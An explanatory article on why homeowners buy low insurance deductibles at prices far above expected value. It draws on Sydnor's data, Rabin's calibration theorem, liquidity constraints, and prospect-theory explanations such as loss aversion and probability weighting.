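# The low-deductible insurance puzzle: why homeowners pay so much to avoid small losses

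## How much did homeowners pay for low deductibles?

The low-deductible insurance puzzle is that many homeowners pay far more to avoid a small loss than the protection returns to them on average. The best-known evidence comes from American home insurance. Sydnor (2010), in *(Over)insuring Modest Risks*, analyzed the records of one large insurer and found that most of its customers had bought low deductibles at prices well above their expected value. The typical buyer of a $500 deductible paid about $100 a year for extra coverage worth about $20. The sums are small, but the standard economic theory of risk has trouble explaining them, because it implies that anyone cautious enough to pay them should also turn down almost any larger gamble, however favorable.

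### One policy and its prices

The premium is the yearly price of an insurance policy. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, defines the deductible as the part of a loss that the household must pay before the insurer pays anything. With a $1,000 deductible, a household with $3,000 of storm damage pays the first $1,000 and the insurer pays the other $2,000. If the damage is only $700, the household pays all of it.

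Insurers usually let customers pay a higher premium for a lower deductible. Sydnor's article shows the choices offered to one customer, whose house was built in 1966 and had an insured value (the most the insurer would pay) of $181,700. Schilbach's MIT lecture slides, *Psychology and Economics* (2020), reproduce the page showing these choices. The first two columns below list them, and the other columns are calculated from those two.

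| Deductible | Premium | Price of this step down | Most it can save per claim | Claims per year needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $504 | | | |
| $500 | $588 | $84 | $500 | 0.17 |
| $250 | $661 | $73 | $250 | 0.29 |
| $100 | $773 | $112 | $150 | 0.75 |

The customer took the $250 deductible, at $157 a year more than the cheapest policy on the menu.

Whether that was a good buy depends on how often the household makes a claim. The claim rate is the average number of paid claims per policy per year, so a rate of 0.1 means one claim every ten years on average. Expected value is the average of the possible money outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. At a claim rate of 0.1, going from a $1,000 to a $500 deductible saves the household at most $500 in one year out of ten, so its expected value is at most $50 a year. The insurer charged $84 a year for it. To break even on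 average, the household would have to make a claim about every six years. For the next step down, to $250, it would have to make a claim every three and a half years, and for the last step, three claims every four years.

### Why theory favored large deductibles

Insurance can be worth buying even when it costs more than the expected payout. Premiums have to cover the insurer's costs as well as its claims, so policyholders as a group get back less than they pay. The classical reason to buy anyway is that a dollar matters more to someone who has just lost a great deal. A family whose house has burned down needs money far more than it did the day before, so it makes sense to pay premiums in exchange for money after a fire. A $500 repair bill does not change most homeowners' circumstances much, so they gain little by insuring against it.

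In 1968 the economist Jan Mossin showed that when the premium exceeds the expected payout, a risk-averse buyer does best to leave some of the risk uninsured. Kenneth Arrow showed that, under the usual assumptions, the best policy leaves small losses to the buyer and covers everything beyond a fixed amount, so that income never drops below a critical level. Arrow (1973), in *Optimal Insurance and Generalized Deductibles*, gives a rule for finding that level. Under the best policy, the buyer's average marginal utility (the value of one more dollar to the buyer) divided by the highest marginal utility equals the share of the premium that comes back as benefits. If the insurer pays back every dollar, the ratio is one, so an extra dollar is worth the same whatever happens and the buyer insures fully. If it pays back 60 cents of each dollar, the buyer should keep a deductible and accept outcomes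 in which an extra dollar is worth up to two-thirds more than average.

Insurers have their own reason to want a deductible. They cannot see how well a household looks after its property, as Liberty Street Economics points out, and a deductible leaves the household with a stake in preventing damage.

People never followed this advice very closely. In 1966 Pashigian, Schkade and Menefee compared the prices of different deductibles in car insurance and concluded that risk-averse drivers should prefer high ones, but drivers mostly bought low ones. *Insurance Demand Anomalies and Regulation* (Schwarcz, 2010) describes later cases. In the 1970s, Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner proposed raising the minimum deductible on car policies from $50 to $100, but backed down after a public outcry. In another case, 57 percent of households that could buy insurance against phone-line repairs did so,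 paying 45 cents a month for an expected benefit of 26 cents. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) reports a series of laboratory experiments in which people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against rare large ones.

The closest earlier study to Sydnor's is Cohen and Einav (2007), *Estimating Risk Preferences from Deductible Choice*, which used data on more than 100,000 car insurance customers in Israel. These customers could typically pay $55 to lower their deductible by $182. That price breaks even at a claim rate of 0.30, but the average rate was 0.245. The low deductible therefore cost the average driver about a quarter more than it was worth, and only 18 percent chose it. This is much less puzzling than the behavior of the American homeowners, most of whom paid a far larger markup.

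### Fifty thousand policies

Sydnor used a random sample of 49,992 standard policies from one company over one year. The records for each policy included the premium for each available deductible, the deductible the customer held and the claims the company paid. The replication data are in a public archive. The averages below come from the article's summary table, which groups customers by the deductible they held.

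| Deductible held | Share of customers | Claim rate | Price of going from $1,000 to $500 | From $500 to $250 | From $250 to $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 17.05% | 0.025 | $130.89 | $113.44 | $174.53 |
| $500 | 47.57% | 0.043 | $99.85 | $86.54 | $133.14 |
| $250 | 35.08% | 0.049 | $85.14 | $73.79 | $113.52 |
| $100 | 0.30% | 0.047 | $75.75 | $65.65 | $101.00 |
| Everyone | 100% | 0.042 | $99.91 | $86.59 | $133.22 |

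Fewer than one customer in five held the highest deductible, and hardly anyone held the lowest. The claim rates in the table are not quite comparable, because the company counted only claims on which it paid something. An $800 loss can be counted as a claim for a customer with a $500 deductible but not for one with a $1,000 deductible, which accounts for part of the gap between 0.025 and 0.043.

The prices differ across the rows because the company started from a base price that rose roughly in line with the value of the home, then multiplied it by a factor for each deductible. A low deductible therefore cost more on an expensive house, although the most it could save on a claim was $500 for everybody. A second customer in the article, with a home insured for $266,100, would have paid $128 for the step that cost the first customer $84, and stayed with the $1,000 deductible. Customers who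 chose the $1,000 deductible had more expensive homes on average, insured for about $266,000, compared with about $181,000 for those who chose the $250 deductible. Perhaps the owners of more expensive homes were reacting to the price, or perhaps they were richer and worried less about a $500 bill.

### What the extra premium bought

Customers with a $500 deductible, the largest group, paid an average of $99.85 a year to lower it from $1,000. They averaged 0.043 claims a year, and the lower deductible saved them at most $500 per claim. Bushong (2025), in *Behavioral Economics*, calculates the expected benefit as 0.043 × $500, or $21.50. These customers paid about 4.6 times that amount.

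At a claim rate of 0.043 per year, the average customer in this group files one claim about every 23 years. Over that time, the customer pays about $2,300 in extra premiums to save $500. A risk-neutral buyer, who cares only about expected value, would accept that price only if the claim rate were at least about 0.20, or one claim every five years.

Customers with a $250 deductible did no better. They paid $85.14 to lower it from $1,000 to $500 and another $73.79 to reach $250, a total of $158.93 to save at most $750 per claim. At their claim rate of 0.049, the expected saving was at most $36.75, so they paid more than four times what the coverage was worth. The second reduction was the worse purchase, at about six times its expected saving of $12.25. The 149 customers with a $100 deductible, too few to matter for the averages, paid $101 to lower it from $250, for an expected saving of about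 $7. It is hard to think of a household that would claim often enough to justify that price and still find a company willing to insure it.

All these benefits are upper limits, because they are calculated as if every loss were at least $1,000. Suppose a burst pipe does $700 of damage. The household would pay $500 with a $500 deductible and the whole $700 with a $1,000 deductible, so the lower deductible saves it $200. It saves the full $500 only when the loss is at least $1,000.

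The correction is small. Sydnor estimates the benefit to the $500 customers at about $20 a year. The price was five times the benefit, which left the average customer about $80 a year worse off than with the $1,000 deductible. (Schwarcz, citing a 2009 version of the study, gives the ratio as about four.) Sydnor found substantial expected savings from switching to the $1,000 deductible at every price customers faced. Extending the estimate to homeowners generally, and holding prices and everything else fixed, Sydnor put the possible savings at roughly $4.8 billion a year.

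The insurer returned about 20 cents in benefits for each extra dollar it charged for the $500 deductible. By Arrow's rule, the purchase was worthwhile only if a dollar is worth about five times as much to a homeowner who has just had a claim and faces the higher deductible as it is on average. A house fire might make a dollar that much more valuable to an uninsured family, but it is hard to see how another $500 bill could do so for the owner of a $200,000 house.

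### What the records leave out

Differences in risk could justify the $500 deductible for only a minority of buyers. Some may have known that their own claim rate was high, perhaps because of an old roof or a large tree over the garage, and for them it could have been a sensible purchase. But the whole group averages 0.043 claims a year, so no more than about a fifth of its members can have a rate of 0.20 or above, even if everyone else never claims. Sampling error is too small to change this, at around 0.0014 for a group of nearly 24,000 customers. An unusually calm year could have lowered the recorded rate, since one storm hits many houses together, but the true rate would have to be more than four times as high to reach 0.20.

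Claims records leave out losses that homeowners chose not to report. Braun, Fader, Bradlow and colleagues (2006), in *Modeling the "Pseudodeductible" in Insurance Claims Decisions*, argue that homeowners have a private threshold above their policy's deductible and do not claim for losses below it. They tested the idea on State Farm records of more than a million policies in six Midwestern states, according to INFORMS's *Homeowners are leaving money on the table*. Not claiming can be reasonable. In an example from the economist Sasha Indarte, a household with a $1,000 deductible and a clean history faces a $1,600 repair. It may prefer to forgo the $600 to keep its future premiums low.

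So homeowners suffer more losses than the claim rate of 0.043 suggests. That does not make the low deductible a better buy, since it saves nothing on a loss the household never reports. If anything, it makes the choice more puzzling, because some people seem to pay extra to cover small losses and then not claim for them. Unreported losses may still help explain the choice, since a buyer who remembers several leaks and broken windows, and means to claim for the next one, may expect the low deductible to pay off much more often than it will.

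The company's files contain nothing about such expectations, customers' wealth, or how actively people chose their deductibles. Long-standing customers held low deductibles more often than new ones, so some of these policies may reflect a decision that nobody had reviewed for years. According to Schilbach, to infer someone's attitude to risk from a choice like this, an economist needs to know the deductibles on offer, their premiums, the probability of a claim and the person's wealth. Sydnor had the first two exactly and could estimate the third. The only information related to wealth was the insured value of the house, which is a poor guide to how much money its owner had in the bank, so any estimate of these customers' risk aversion has to start with an assumption about their wealth.

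## Why can ordinary risk aversion not explain these choices?

The classical reason for buying insurance is that a dollar matters more after a loss. Expected-utility theory formalizes this by assigning a utility to every level of final wealth. An option's expected utility is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, and people choose the option with the highest expected utility. In this theory, people are risk-averse only because each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. A homeowner who pays $100 for coverage that pays out $20 on average must therefore have a utility curve that bends very sharply over a few hundred dollars. The same curve has implausible implications for larger sums.

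### What a choice of deductible implies

Suppose a homeowner has wealth w, pays a premium P for a policy with deductible D, and has a probability π of making a claim during the year. As Schilbach sets it out, the value of the policy is

π·u(w − P − D) + (1 − π)·u(w − P)

where u is utility. With probability π the homeowner has a loss and pays both the premium and the deductible; otherwise the premium is the only cost. The formula allows at most one loss a year and treats every loss as larger than the deductible. It also assumes that the homeowner knows the true probability and faces no other risk to wealth.

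Two coefficients measure how sharply u curves. The coefficient of absolute risk aversion is the proportional rate at which marginal utility falls as wealth rises. If it is 0.001, an extra dollar of wealth lowers marginal utility by about 0.1 percent. The coefficient of relative risk aversion is the absolute coefficient multiplied by wealth, and it gives the percentage fall in marginal utility when wealth rises by 1 percent.

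A customer's choice of deductible puts limits on these coefficients. A customer who takes a $500 deductible instead of $1,000 must be risk-averse enough to think the reduction worth its price, which sets a lower bound. The same customer turned down the $250 deductible, so they cannot be risk-averse enough to think that further reduction worth its price, which sets an upper bound. Customers who chose the $1,000 deductible give only an upper bound, and those who chose the $100 deductible give only a lower bound.

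The easiest utility function to work with is u(x) = −e^(−rx), which has the same absolute risk aversion r at every level of wealth. Wealth then cancels out of the comparison, so there is no need to guess it. A customer who has to pay $100 to go from $1,000 to $500 is indifferent between the two policies when

e^(100r) × (π·e^(500r) + 1 − π) = π·e^(1000r) + 1 − π

At a claim rate of 0.043, the solution is about 0.0022 per dollar (0.00225 to one more digit). Anyone less risk-averse than that should keep the $1,000 deductible. Going on to $250 for another $87 is worthwhile only above about 0.0065, so the typical $500 customer lies somewhere between the two figures. (This is an illustrative calculation from Sydnor's averages, not one of Sydnor's own results.)

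A coefficient of 0.0022 makes a dollar worth more than nine times as much to someone who is $1,000 poorer, and less than a ninth as much to someone who is $1,000 richer. The value of extra money falls so fast that even an unlimited prize raises utility by only a fixed amount, and a loss of (ln 2)/r, or about $310, lowers it by just as much. This homeowner would therefore refuse to risk more than about $310 on a fair coin flip, even to win $1 billion.

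### Estimates for new customers

Sydnor calculated such bounds for 6,265 customers who had joined the company during the sample year, so their policies could not reflect old decisions. Three in five had chosen a $500 or $250 deductible. Sydnor assumed their utility functions had constant relative risk aversion and, because he did not know their wealth, tried a wide range of values for it.

The table shows the median bounds on relative risk aversion, based on a claim rate estimated for each customer. The last column shows the share of customers with $500 and $250 deductibles who, even at their lower bounds, would refuse any 50/50 gamble that risked losing $1,000, however much they could win.

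| Assumed wealth | $1,000 deductible | $500 deductible | $250 deductible | Would refuse every such gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | at most 2,979 | 2,013 to 5,406 | 4,621 to 14,650 | 99.9% |
| $500,000 | at most 1,488 | 1,005 to 2,700 | 2,308 to 7,319 | 99.9% |
| Insured value of the home | at most 690 | 353 to 947 | 711 to 2,244 | 99.8% |
| $100,000 | at most 294 | 199 to 535 | 458 to 1,452 | 99.9% |
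| $50,000 | at most 145 | 98 to 265 | 226 to 718 | 99.8% |
| $5,000 | at most 7 | 6 to 21 | 18 to 58 | 92.9% |

Sydnor used the average claim rate for each deductible instead of individual estimates. Assuming wealth of $1 million, he got a lower bound of 1,839 on relative risk aversion for customers with the $500 deductible, which implied that 100.0 percent of them would refuse the gamble.

The coefficients shrink down the table mainly because relative risk aversion is absolute risk aversion multiplied by wealth. Dividing 2,013 by $1 million or 98 by $50,000 gives about 0.002 per dollar. Assuming less wealth therefore makes the coefficient look more normal without making the behavior any less strange. The lower bound reaches single digits only at $5,000 of wealth, and few people with a $200,000 house have so little. Even at that level, more than nine in ten customers would refuse every gamble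 with a $1,000 loss. The result also isn't driven by a few unusually anxious customers. At $50,000 of wealth, the lower bound for the $500 customers is still 84 at the twenty-fifth percentile.

Choices with large stakes usually point to much lower figures. Economists often assume a coefficient between 0 and 2, according to Schilbach, who gives the example of someone whose wealth will be either $50,000 or $100,000 with equal chances. With a coefficient of 2, that person would swap the gamble for a sure $66,667. With 30, a sure $51,209 would be enough, and Schilbach remarks that such a person would probably not leave the house. With 98, by the same formula, the figure is about $50,360, so this person would give up an even chance of an extra $50,000 for $360. (Some choices about large losses do suggest extreme caution: Collier, Schwartz and colleagues (2017), in *Risk Preferences in Small and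 Large Stakes*, needed a median coefficient of at least 112 to explain how much flood coverage households bought.)

A homeowner with a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2 has almost no reason to buy a low deductible. With $50,000 of wealth, that homeowner would pay only about 60 cents a year more than the expected benefit of the $500 deductible, while the actual customers paid about $80 more than that benefit.

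### Rabin's calibration theorem

Switching to a utility function that bends sharply over small losses and gently over large ones does little to help ordinary risk aversion explain these choices. In 2000, the economist Matthew Rabin proved in a calibration theorem that, under expected utility, noticeable risk aversion over small stakes implies absurd risk aversion over large ones. The theorem assumes only that an extra dollar never adds more utility than the one before, so it doesn't depend on a particular function.

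Schilbach considers someone who would refuse a 50/50 bet to lose $10 or win $11 at any level of wealth. The next $11 must then be worth no more to this person than the last $10, so each of the next eleven dollars is worth, on average, at most 10/11 as much as each of the last ten. Since marginal utility never rises with wealth, the dollar at the top of this $21 range is worth at most 10/11 as much as the dollar at the bottom.

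If the person were $21 richer, they would still refuse the bet, so their marginal utility again falls to at most 10/11 of its previous level over the next $21. After $42 it is at most 83 percent of what it was at the start, and after $420 at most about 15 percent. An extra $840 barely changes the person's circumstances, yet they would then value another dollar only about 2 percent as much as before. The value of further gains shrinks so fast that all possible winnings together are worth less than a loss of $100. The person must therefore refuse a 50/50 bet to lose $100 or win any amount at all.

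Hardly anyone behaves like that, so either people do not refuse the small bet that consistently, or they do not maximize the expected utility of their wealth.

Rabin and Sydnor reach much the same conclusion from different assumptions. Rabin assumes that the person would refuse the bet across a whole range of wealth, but doesn't need a specific formula for utility. Sydnor uses real purchases, each made at whatever wealth the customer had, and therefore needs a formula to infer how customers would treat other gambles. A utility curve with a sharp bend exactly at present wealth would avoid Sydnor's conclusion. But every customer's bend would have to sit at their own present wealth and move whenever they got richer or poorer, which is impossible if utility is a fixed function of final wealth.

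Safra and Segal (2008) show in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* that arguments like Rabin's also apply to general theories that drop expected utility, so replacing it with another rule does not automatically solve the puzzle.

### Defenses of expected utility

One reply keeps expected utility but applies it to income instead of wealth. Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, describes James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj's view that Rabin's problem affects the expected utility of wealth but not the expected utility of income. The theory's axioms do not specify what the outcomes must be. If people attach utility directly to winning $11 or losing $10, making them $21 richer beforehand changes nothing. Refusing the bet at every level of wealth then reflects only how they value small wins and losses, so Rabin's argument cannot get past its first step.

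Defining utility over income rather than wealth is a fair answer to Rabin, but it helps much less with the deductibles. The calculation with constant absolute risk aversion never depended on wealth, so it still implies that the same homeowner would refuse to risk $350 for $1 billion. Utility of income can fit choices over both small and large stakes only if it curves much more sharply near zero than further out. A kink where gains turn into losses would produce that shape, but the theory would then look a lot like loss aversion.

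Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Roberto Serrano reasonably doubted that people refuse the small bet at all levels of wealth. Someone with a constant relative risk aversion of 2 would refuse to risk $10 to win $11 only if their entire wealth were $220 or less. But refusals over a wealth range of about $840 are enough for Rabin's argument, because they bring marginal utility down to 2 percent of its starting value.

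Cohen and Einav found that among Israeli drivers, most indicators of income and wealth went with higher absolute risk aversion. The opposite pattern, in which people stop worrying about small sums as they get richer, would have helped the defense of ordinary risk aversion. Cohen and Einav compared different people, so their result does not show what one driver would do after a raise, but it gives no sign that richer people worry less about small losses. Sydnor's estimates also do not rely on anyone refusing the same bet at several levels of wealth.

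*Liquidity Constraints and the Value of Insurance* (Ericson and Sydnor, 2018) summarizes a more promising explanation that Raj Chetty and Adam Szeidl offered in 2007. Households have commitments that they cannot easily change, and this makes them act as if they were more risk-averse. A family that cannot quickly reduce its mortgage or car payments has to take an unexpected bill out of everything else, so losing $500 hurts more than its share of total wealth would suggest. A very large gain or loss, by contrast, would make it worthwhile to move house. Caution over small sums therefore need not imply the same caution over large ones, as Rabin's argument assumed it would. However, the effect looks too small to explain the deductible choices. Even if a household had only $5,000 with which to absorb the deductible, Sydnor's estimates would still require a risk-aversion coefficient of at least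 6 at the median, three times the top of the usual range.

Ericson and Sydnor argue that a shortage of cash could explain these choices. In their model, the policy lasts a year but the household budgets month by month. In the most extreme version, the household can neither borrow nor save, so a deductible comes entirely out of one month's income, while monthly premiums spread the cost of a lower deductible over the year. Insurance then partly substitutes for a loan. This could matter for many people, since they cite evidence that around 40 percent of American adults live hand to mouth and could not cover a $400 emergency expense from cash.

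A rough calculation suggests that ordinary risk aversion can explain the choice for households with very tight budgets. With a relative risk aversion of 1, a household that has $2,000 to spend each month, no savings, no credit and a 4.3 percent chance of a claim in the year would pay about $35 a year to lower its deductible from $1,000 to $500. With a relative risk aversion of 3, it would pay about $95, which is close to the average price. But if it had $4,000 a month, it would pay only about $40, even with a relative risk aversion of 3.

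Some of the insurer's customers may have been that short of cash, but this is harder to believe of most of them. Sydnor thought borrowing constraints were an unlikely explanation for people with fairly expensive homes. A homeowner who kept the $1,000 deductible and saved the $100 each year would have the extra $500 after five years, and the average customer with a $500 deductible went 23 years between claims. Ericson and Sydnor say their results do not prove that shortage of cash caused the apparent mistakes in earlier studies, and they cite substantial evidence that confusion about insurance was part of the cause.

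### Other estimates of risk aversion

Cohen and Einav let both claim rates and risk aversion vary from driver to driver. They estimated how claim rates varied from the drivers' claims, and how risk aversion varied from their choices of deductible. The mean coefficient of absolute risk aversion was 0.0019 per dollar, not far from that of the American homeowners. Someone with this coefficient would be indifferent between accepting and refusing a coin flip to win $100 or lose $56. Using average annual income in place of wealth, Cohen and Einav estimated the coefficient of relative risk aversion at about 97, or 44 if absolute risk aversion is constant.

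The median driver was almost risk-neutral over sums of around $100, with a coefficient of relative risk aversion well below one. A very cautious minority raised the mean, and the estimate of how cautious they were depends partly on the statistical distribution that Cohen and Einav assumed. Expected utility theory can therefore explain most Israeli drivers' choices without much difficulty, whereas it needs an extreme coefficient to explain the choices of most homeowners in Sydnor's sample.

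A more recent and much larger study, Jung and Jung's *Economics of Property Insurance* (2025), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, analyzed about 8.7 million American home policies. It estimated a mean risk aversion of 79 and a median of 61. Jung and Jung looked for the coefficient at which a household would be indifferent between having its policy and having no insurance at all. In their model the insurer sets the deductible, and they did not study how people choose from a menu of deductibles. Their estimate therefore reflects how much people pay for protection against all kinds of damage, including disasters. It does not confirm Sydnor's result, because it has little bearing on what people would pay to avoid another $500 of a loss.

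These households also may not have been entirely free to choose whether to insure. The data come from mortgage servicers, which must ensure that borrowers keep their homes insured, so many of the households had little choice.

Liberty Street Economics published a summary of the contract data in April 2026, without the estimates of risk aversion. The most common deductible in the summary is $1,000, the highest option on the menu Sydnor studied. Homeowners may have become more willing to bear small losses, or insurers may now offer fewer low deductibles. To tell which, one would need the prices of the deductibles that people turned down.

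The figure of 79 also seems to be on a different scale from Sydnor's. Jung and Jung express losses as a share of the cost of rebuilding the house, which averages about $445,000 in their data. For a house at that average, 79 is equivalent to roughly 0.0002 per dollar, less than a tenth of the coefficient needed to explain choosing the $500 deductible. A homeowner with that coefficient would pay about $24 a year for the lower deductible, while the customers in Sydnor's data paid $100.

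## Can loss aversion or probability weighting explain them?

In expected utility theory, people evaluate a $500 loss by its effect on their total wealth, which is small. In prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people compare outcomes with a reference point, such as what they have now or expected to have. They are loss-averse, meaning that a loss matters more to them than a gain of the same size. They also overweight small probabilities, choosing as if an unlikely event were more likely than they believe it to be. A homeowner who hates losing $500 and treats a 4 percent risk like a 10 percent one might well pay $100 for a lower deductible. But this explanation works only if the homeowner doesn't also count the $100 payment as a loss.

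### Losses measured from current wealth

If the reference point is current wealth, the premium and the deductible are both losses. Loss aversion makes both feel worse by the same factor, so it cancels out of the comparison.

The remaining explanation is diminishing sensitivity, which means that each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. In a Kahneman and Tversky problem that Schilbach reproduces, 92 percent of respondents preferred an 80 percent chance of losing 4,000 Israeli pounds to a certain loss of 3,000, although the gamble lost 3,200 on average. A high deductible reduces a certain loss, the premium, in exchange for a larger possible loss, so diminishing sensitivity favors it.

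Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (2007), restate the choice facing Sydnor's average customer in round numbers. With the high deductible, the customer has a 95 percent chance of losing $600 and a 5 percent chance of losing $1,600. With the low deductible, those losses become $700 and $1,200. Kőszegi and Rabin suspect that most people shown the choice this way would take the high deductible, and typical versions of prospect theory predict the same.

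Overweighting the small chance of a claim makes the lower deductible more attractive, but not enough to explain why people choose it. With the parameter values that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, the extra premium still hurts the average customer with a $500 deductible more than twice as much as the lower deductible helps.

### When the premium is not a loss

Loss aversion could still explain low deductibles if people do not feel ordinary spending as a loss. Nathan Novemsky and Kahneman argued in 2005 that spending money already budgeted for a purchase does not hurt the way an unexpected bill does. A homeowner who budgets for insurance every year would then count an extra $100 of premium as $100, but a $500 repair bill as much more than $500.

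Kőszegi and Rabin get a similar result by making the reference point what the person recently expected to happen. In their example, someone faces a 50 percent chance of having to pay $100 and can insure against it for $55. If she had expected to pay nothing, the $55 is a loss, and she prefers to go uninsured. If she had expected to buy the insurance, paying $55 is neither a gain nor a loss. Going without it would then give her an even chance of being $55 better off or $45 worse off than she expected, so she buys it if losses count twice as much as gains.

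This fits home insurance fairly well, since homeowners pay the premium every year but rarely have a loss such as a burst pipe. Sydnor favored this kind of explanation, in which the expected premium does not count as a loss. His calibration used cumulative prospect theory, the 1992 version of prospect theory, and Collier and colleagues report that it explained the choices more plausibly than expected utility did.

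### Working the sums

The calculations that follow are illustrative and are not Sydnor's own. They apply Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, which come from laboratory gambles, to the average customer with a $500 deductible. For losses, their weighting function is

w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

Probability weighting turns a claim rate of 4.3 percent into a weight of about 10 percent. At that weight, saving $500 is worth about $51. If the customer sees the deductible as a loss but not the premium, loss aversion multiplies that value by 2.25, and the customer would pay up to $114.

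| Included in the calculation | Most the customer would pay to go from $1,000 to $500 |
|---|---|
| Expected value only | $21.50 |
| Loss aversion | $48 |
| Probability weighting | $51 |
| Both | $114 |
| Both, with diminishing sensitivity | $77 |

The average price was about $100, so neither loss aversion nor probability weighting alone justifies the purchase, but the two together do. They also explain why these customers stopped at $500. By the same calculation, the next reduction, to $250, was worth $57 to them but cost $87. The two together explain less well why other customers chose $250, since those customers paid $74 for a final reduction worth about $62.

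The result no longer holds in the last row of the table, which uses Tversky and Kahneman's value function. This function raises each loss to the power 0.88, so the second $500 of a loss counts about 16 percent less than the first, and a small sum such as $100 counts for relatively more. The customer would now pay at most $77 for the lower deductible and should keep the $1,000 one.

The $77 applies only if customers consider the extra $100 by itself. If they instead compare a whole premium of $716 with one of $616, the extra $100 falls on a flatter part of the curve, and they again prefer the low deductible. Prospect theory can therefore explain the typical choice, but only if customers compare whole premiums, and we can't tell from the insurer's records whether they did.

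### Separating curved utility from distorted probabilities

A better test would estimate these quantities from insurance choices instead of taking them from laboratory experiments. *The Nature of Risk Preferences* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2013) did this with 4,170 households that had bought both car and home insurance from a large American company in 2005 or 2006. Each household had chosen one deductible for collisions, one for other damage to the car and one for the home. The study used only each household's first choices, as Sydnor's estimates for new customers did.

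The method relies on menus with at least three deductibles because a single choice could reflect either probability weighting or ordinary risk aversion. Suppose a household has a 5 percent chance of a claim and would pay at most $50 to lower its deductible from $1,000 to $500. It might have no ordinary risk aversion but treat the 5 percent chance as 10 percent. Or it might use the correct probability and have a sharply curved utility function, with an absolute risk aversion of 0.00222 per dollar.

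The amount a household would pay for the next reduction, from $500 to $250, can separate probability distortion from curved utility. A household that only distorts the probability would pay $25, half what it would pay for the first reduction, because the coverage is half as large. A household with curved utility would pay only $18.61, because the deepest part of a loss hurts most and the first reduction has already removed it. Barseghyan and colleagues could estimate the curvature and the distortion separately by observing how choices changed with prices among households with similar risks.

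The estimated distortions were large. Households acted as if a 2 percent chance of a claim were 8.3 percent, a 5 percent chance 11.1 percent and a 10 percent chance 15.6 percent. Allowing for this distortion lowered the model's estimate of absolute risk aversion from 0.0129, nearly six times what Sydnor's averages imply, to 0.00064.

That is still a lot of curvature for large stakes. With the exponential utility function used earlier, it would make someone refuse to risk more than about $1,080 on a fair coin flip, whatever the prize. But the form of the utility function affects the estimate of curvature much more than the estimate of the distortion. When Barseghyan and colleagues assumed constant relative risk aversion instead, the average coefficient of relative risk aversion was 0.37 or lower, well within the usual range, and the distortions became slightly larger. Probability distortion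 therefore improves on expected utility, because it explains caution about deductibles without requiring absurd caution about everything else.

The model describes households in general better than it predicts any one household's choices. It includes random error in each choice, and in simulations this error changed which home deductible a household chose about half the time, though usually by only one step on the menu.

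The estimated distortion also does not fully explain the choices of Sydnor's customers. It raises a claim rate of 4.3 percent to a probability of about 10.4 percent, which makes the $500 deductible worth about $52. Adding the estimated curvature of 0.00064 brings that to roughly $68, well short of the $100 price. However, the samples differ. Households in the 2013 study bought both car and home insurance, and their average predicted chance of a home claim was 8.4 percent, about twice the claim rate in Sydnor's data.

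### Why expectation-based loss aversion has the wrong shape

Loss aversion measured from expectations can also make people act as if a claim were more likely than it is. When someone chooses a policy well in advance, the choice itself determines what they expect, and having no claim becomes part of the standard against which a claim feels like a loss. Barseghyan and colleagues show that a household with a true claim probability μ then acts as if the probability were

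Ω = μ + Λμ(1 − μ)

where Λ measures the strength of loss aversion. If Λ is zero, there is no distortion.

But this distortion almost vanishes when the risk is very small and then grows quickly. To turn 2 percent into 8.3 percent, Λ has to be about 3.2, but that would turn 10 percent into 39 percent, far above the estimated 15.6. A Λ of 0.62 fits the 10 percent risk but turns 2 percent into only 3.2. No single value fits both, because the households added roughly six percentage points to both small and moderate risks. Disappointment aversion, a related theory in which people dislike outcomes worse than the gamble's value to them, fails for the same reason. Loss aversion may still play a part alongside probability weighting, but the data cannot show how large a part.

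Sydnor's prices are also hard to explain with expectation-based loss aversion alone. To justify paying $100 at a claim rate of 4.3 percent, Λ would have to be about 3.8. The same person would then pay up to about $725 to avoid a 50 percent chance of losing $500. This is a dominated option, because the buyer would be better off keeping the risk whether or not the loss occurred. Kőszegi and Rabin know that their theory allows such choices and regard them as an extreme form of the caution people show when they pick low deductibles. It seems more natural to conclude that something besides expectation-based loss aversion is driving the choice of low deductibles.

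### Flood insurance

Probability weighting also helps explain insurance choices about much larger risks. Collier and colleagues studied 103,080 households with policies from the National Flood Insurance Program, the federal program that sells nearly all residential flood insurance in the United States. Each household chose a deductible between $500 and $5,000 and a coverage limit, the most the policy would pay. More than 94 percent took one of the two lowest deductibles, and 77 percent insured the full cost of rebuilding.

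Under expected utility, the deductible choices implied a median relative risk aversion of 108, close to the minimum of 112 needed to explain the coverage limits. Adding probability weighting improved the predictions for both choices. The share of deductibles predicted correctly rose from 47 to 66 percent. Expected utility underpredicted coverage limits by an average of 34 percentage points of the rebuilding cost, while the model with weighting overpredicted them by only 2 points.

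The typical household had a 1.33 percent chance of a flood each year, but it chose a deductible as if the chance were 10 percent and a coverage limit as if it were 3.3 percent. This difference is harder to explain by a fixed belief about floods, or a fixed way of weighting that belief, because the household should then act on the same chance in both choices.

### Weighting or misperception

None of these studies observed what people believed. A household that acts as if its risk were 10 percent may know that the true figure is 4 percent and give it extra weight, or it may think the risk is 10 percent. Barseghyan and colleagues say that their data cannot separate probability weighting from risk misperception. The same estimates might also reflect buyers who overlook some options or find the comparison too complex.

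According to Schilbach, Sydnor doubted that misperception explained the puzzle because people would have to overestimate their risk enormously, including many who had been with the company for over 15 years. Someone who thought the annual chance of a claim was 20 percent would have expected three claims in that time, while the average customer had fewer than one. This is a good argument against a belief of 20 percent but a much weaker one against 10 percent, since someone who expected one or two claims would hardly be surprised to have one or none. A mistaken belief of 10 percent would be enough to explain their choices if loss aversion accounts for the rest of their willingness to pay.

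Another approach is to measure people's risk attitudes separately and test whether they predict what insurance people buy. *Predicting Insurance Demand from Risk Attitudes* (Jaspersen, Ragin and Sydnor, 2019) did this in an experiment with 1,730 people. The experiment measured each person's utility curvature, probability weighting, loss aversion and preference for certainty, and offered them twelve insurance choices with different prices and probabilities of loss. Some measures correlated with the choices, but they explained little of the difference between people. Probability weighting may describe the average buyer without being a stable trait that makes one person buy more insurance than another.

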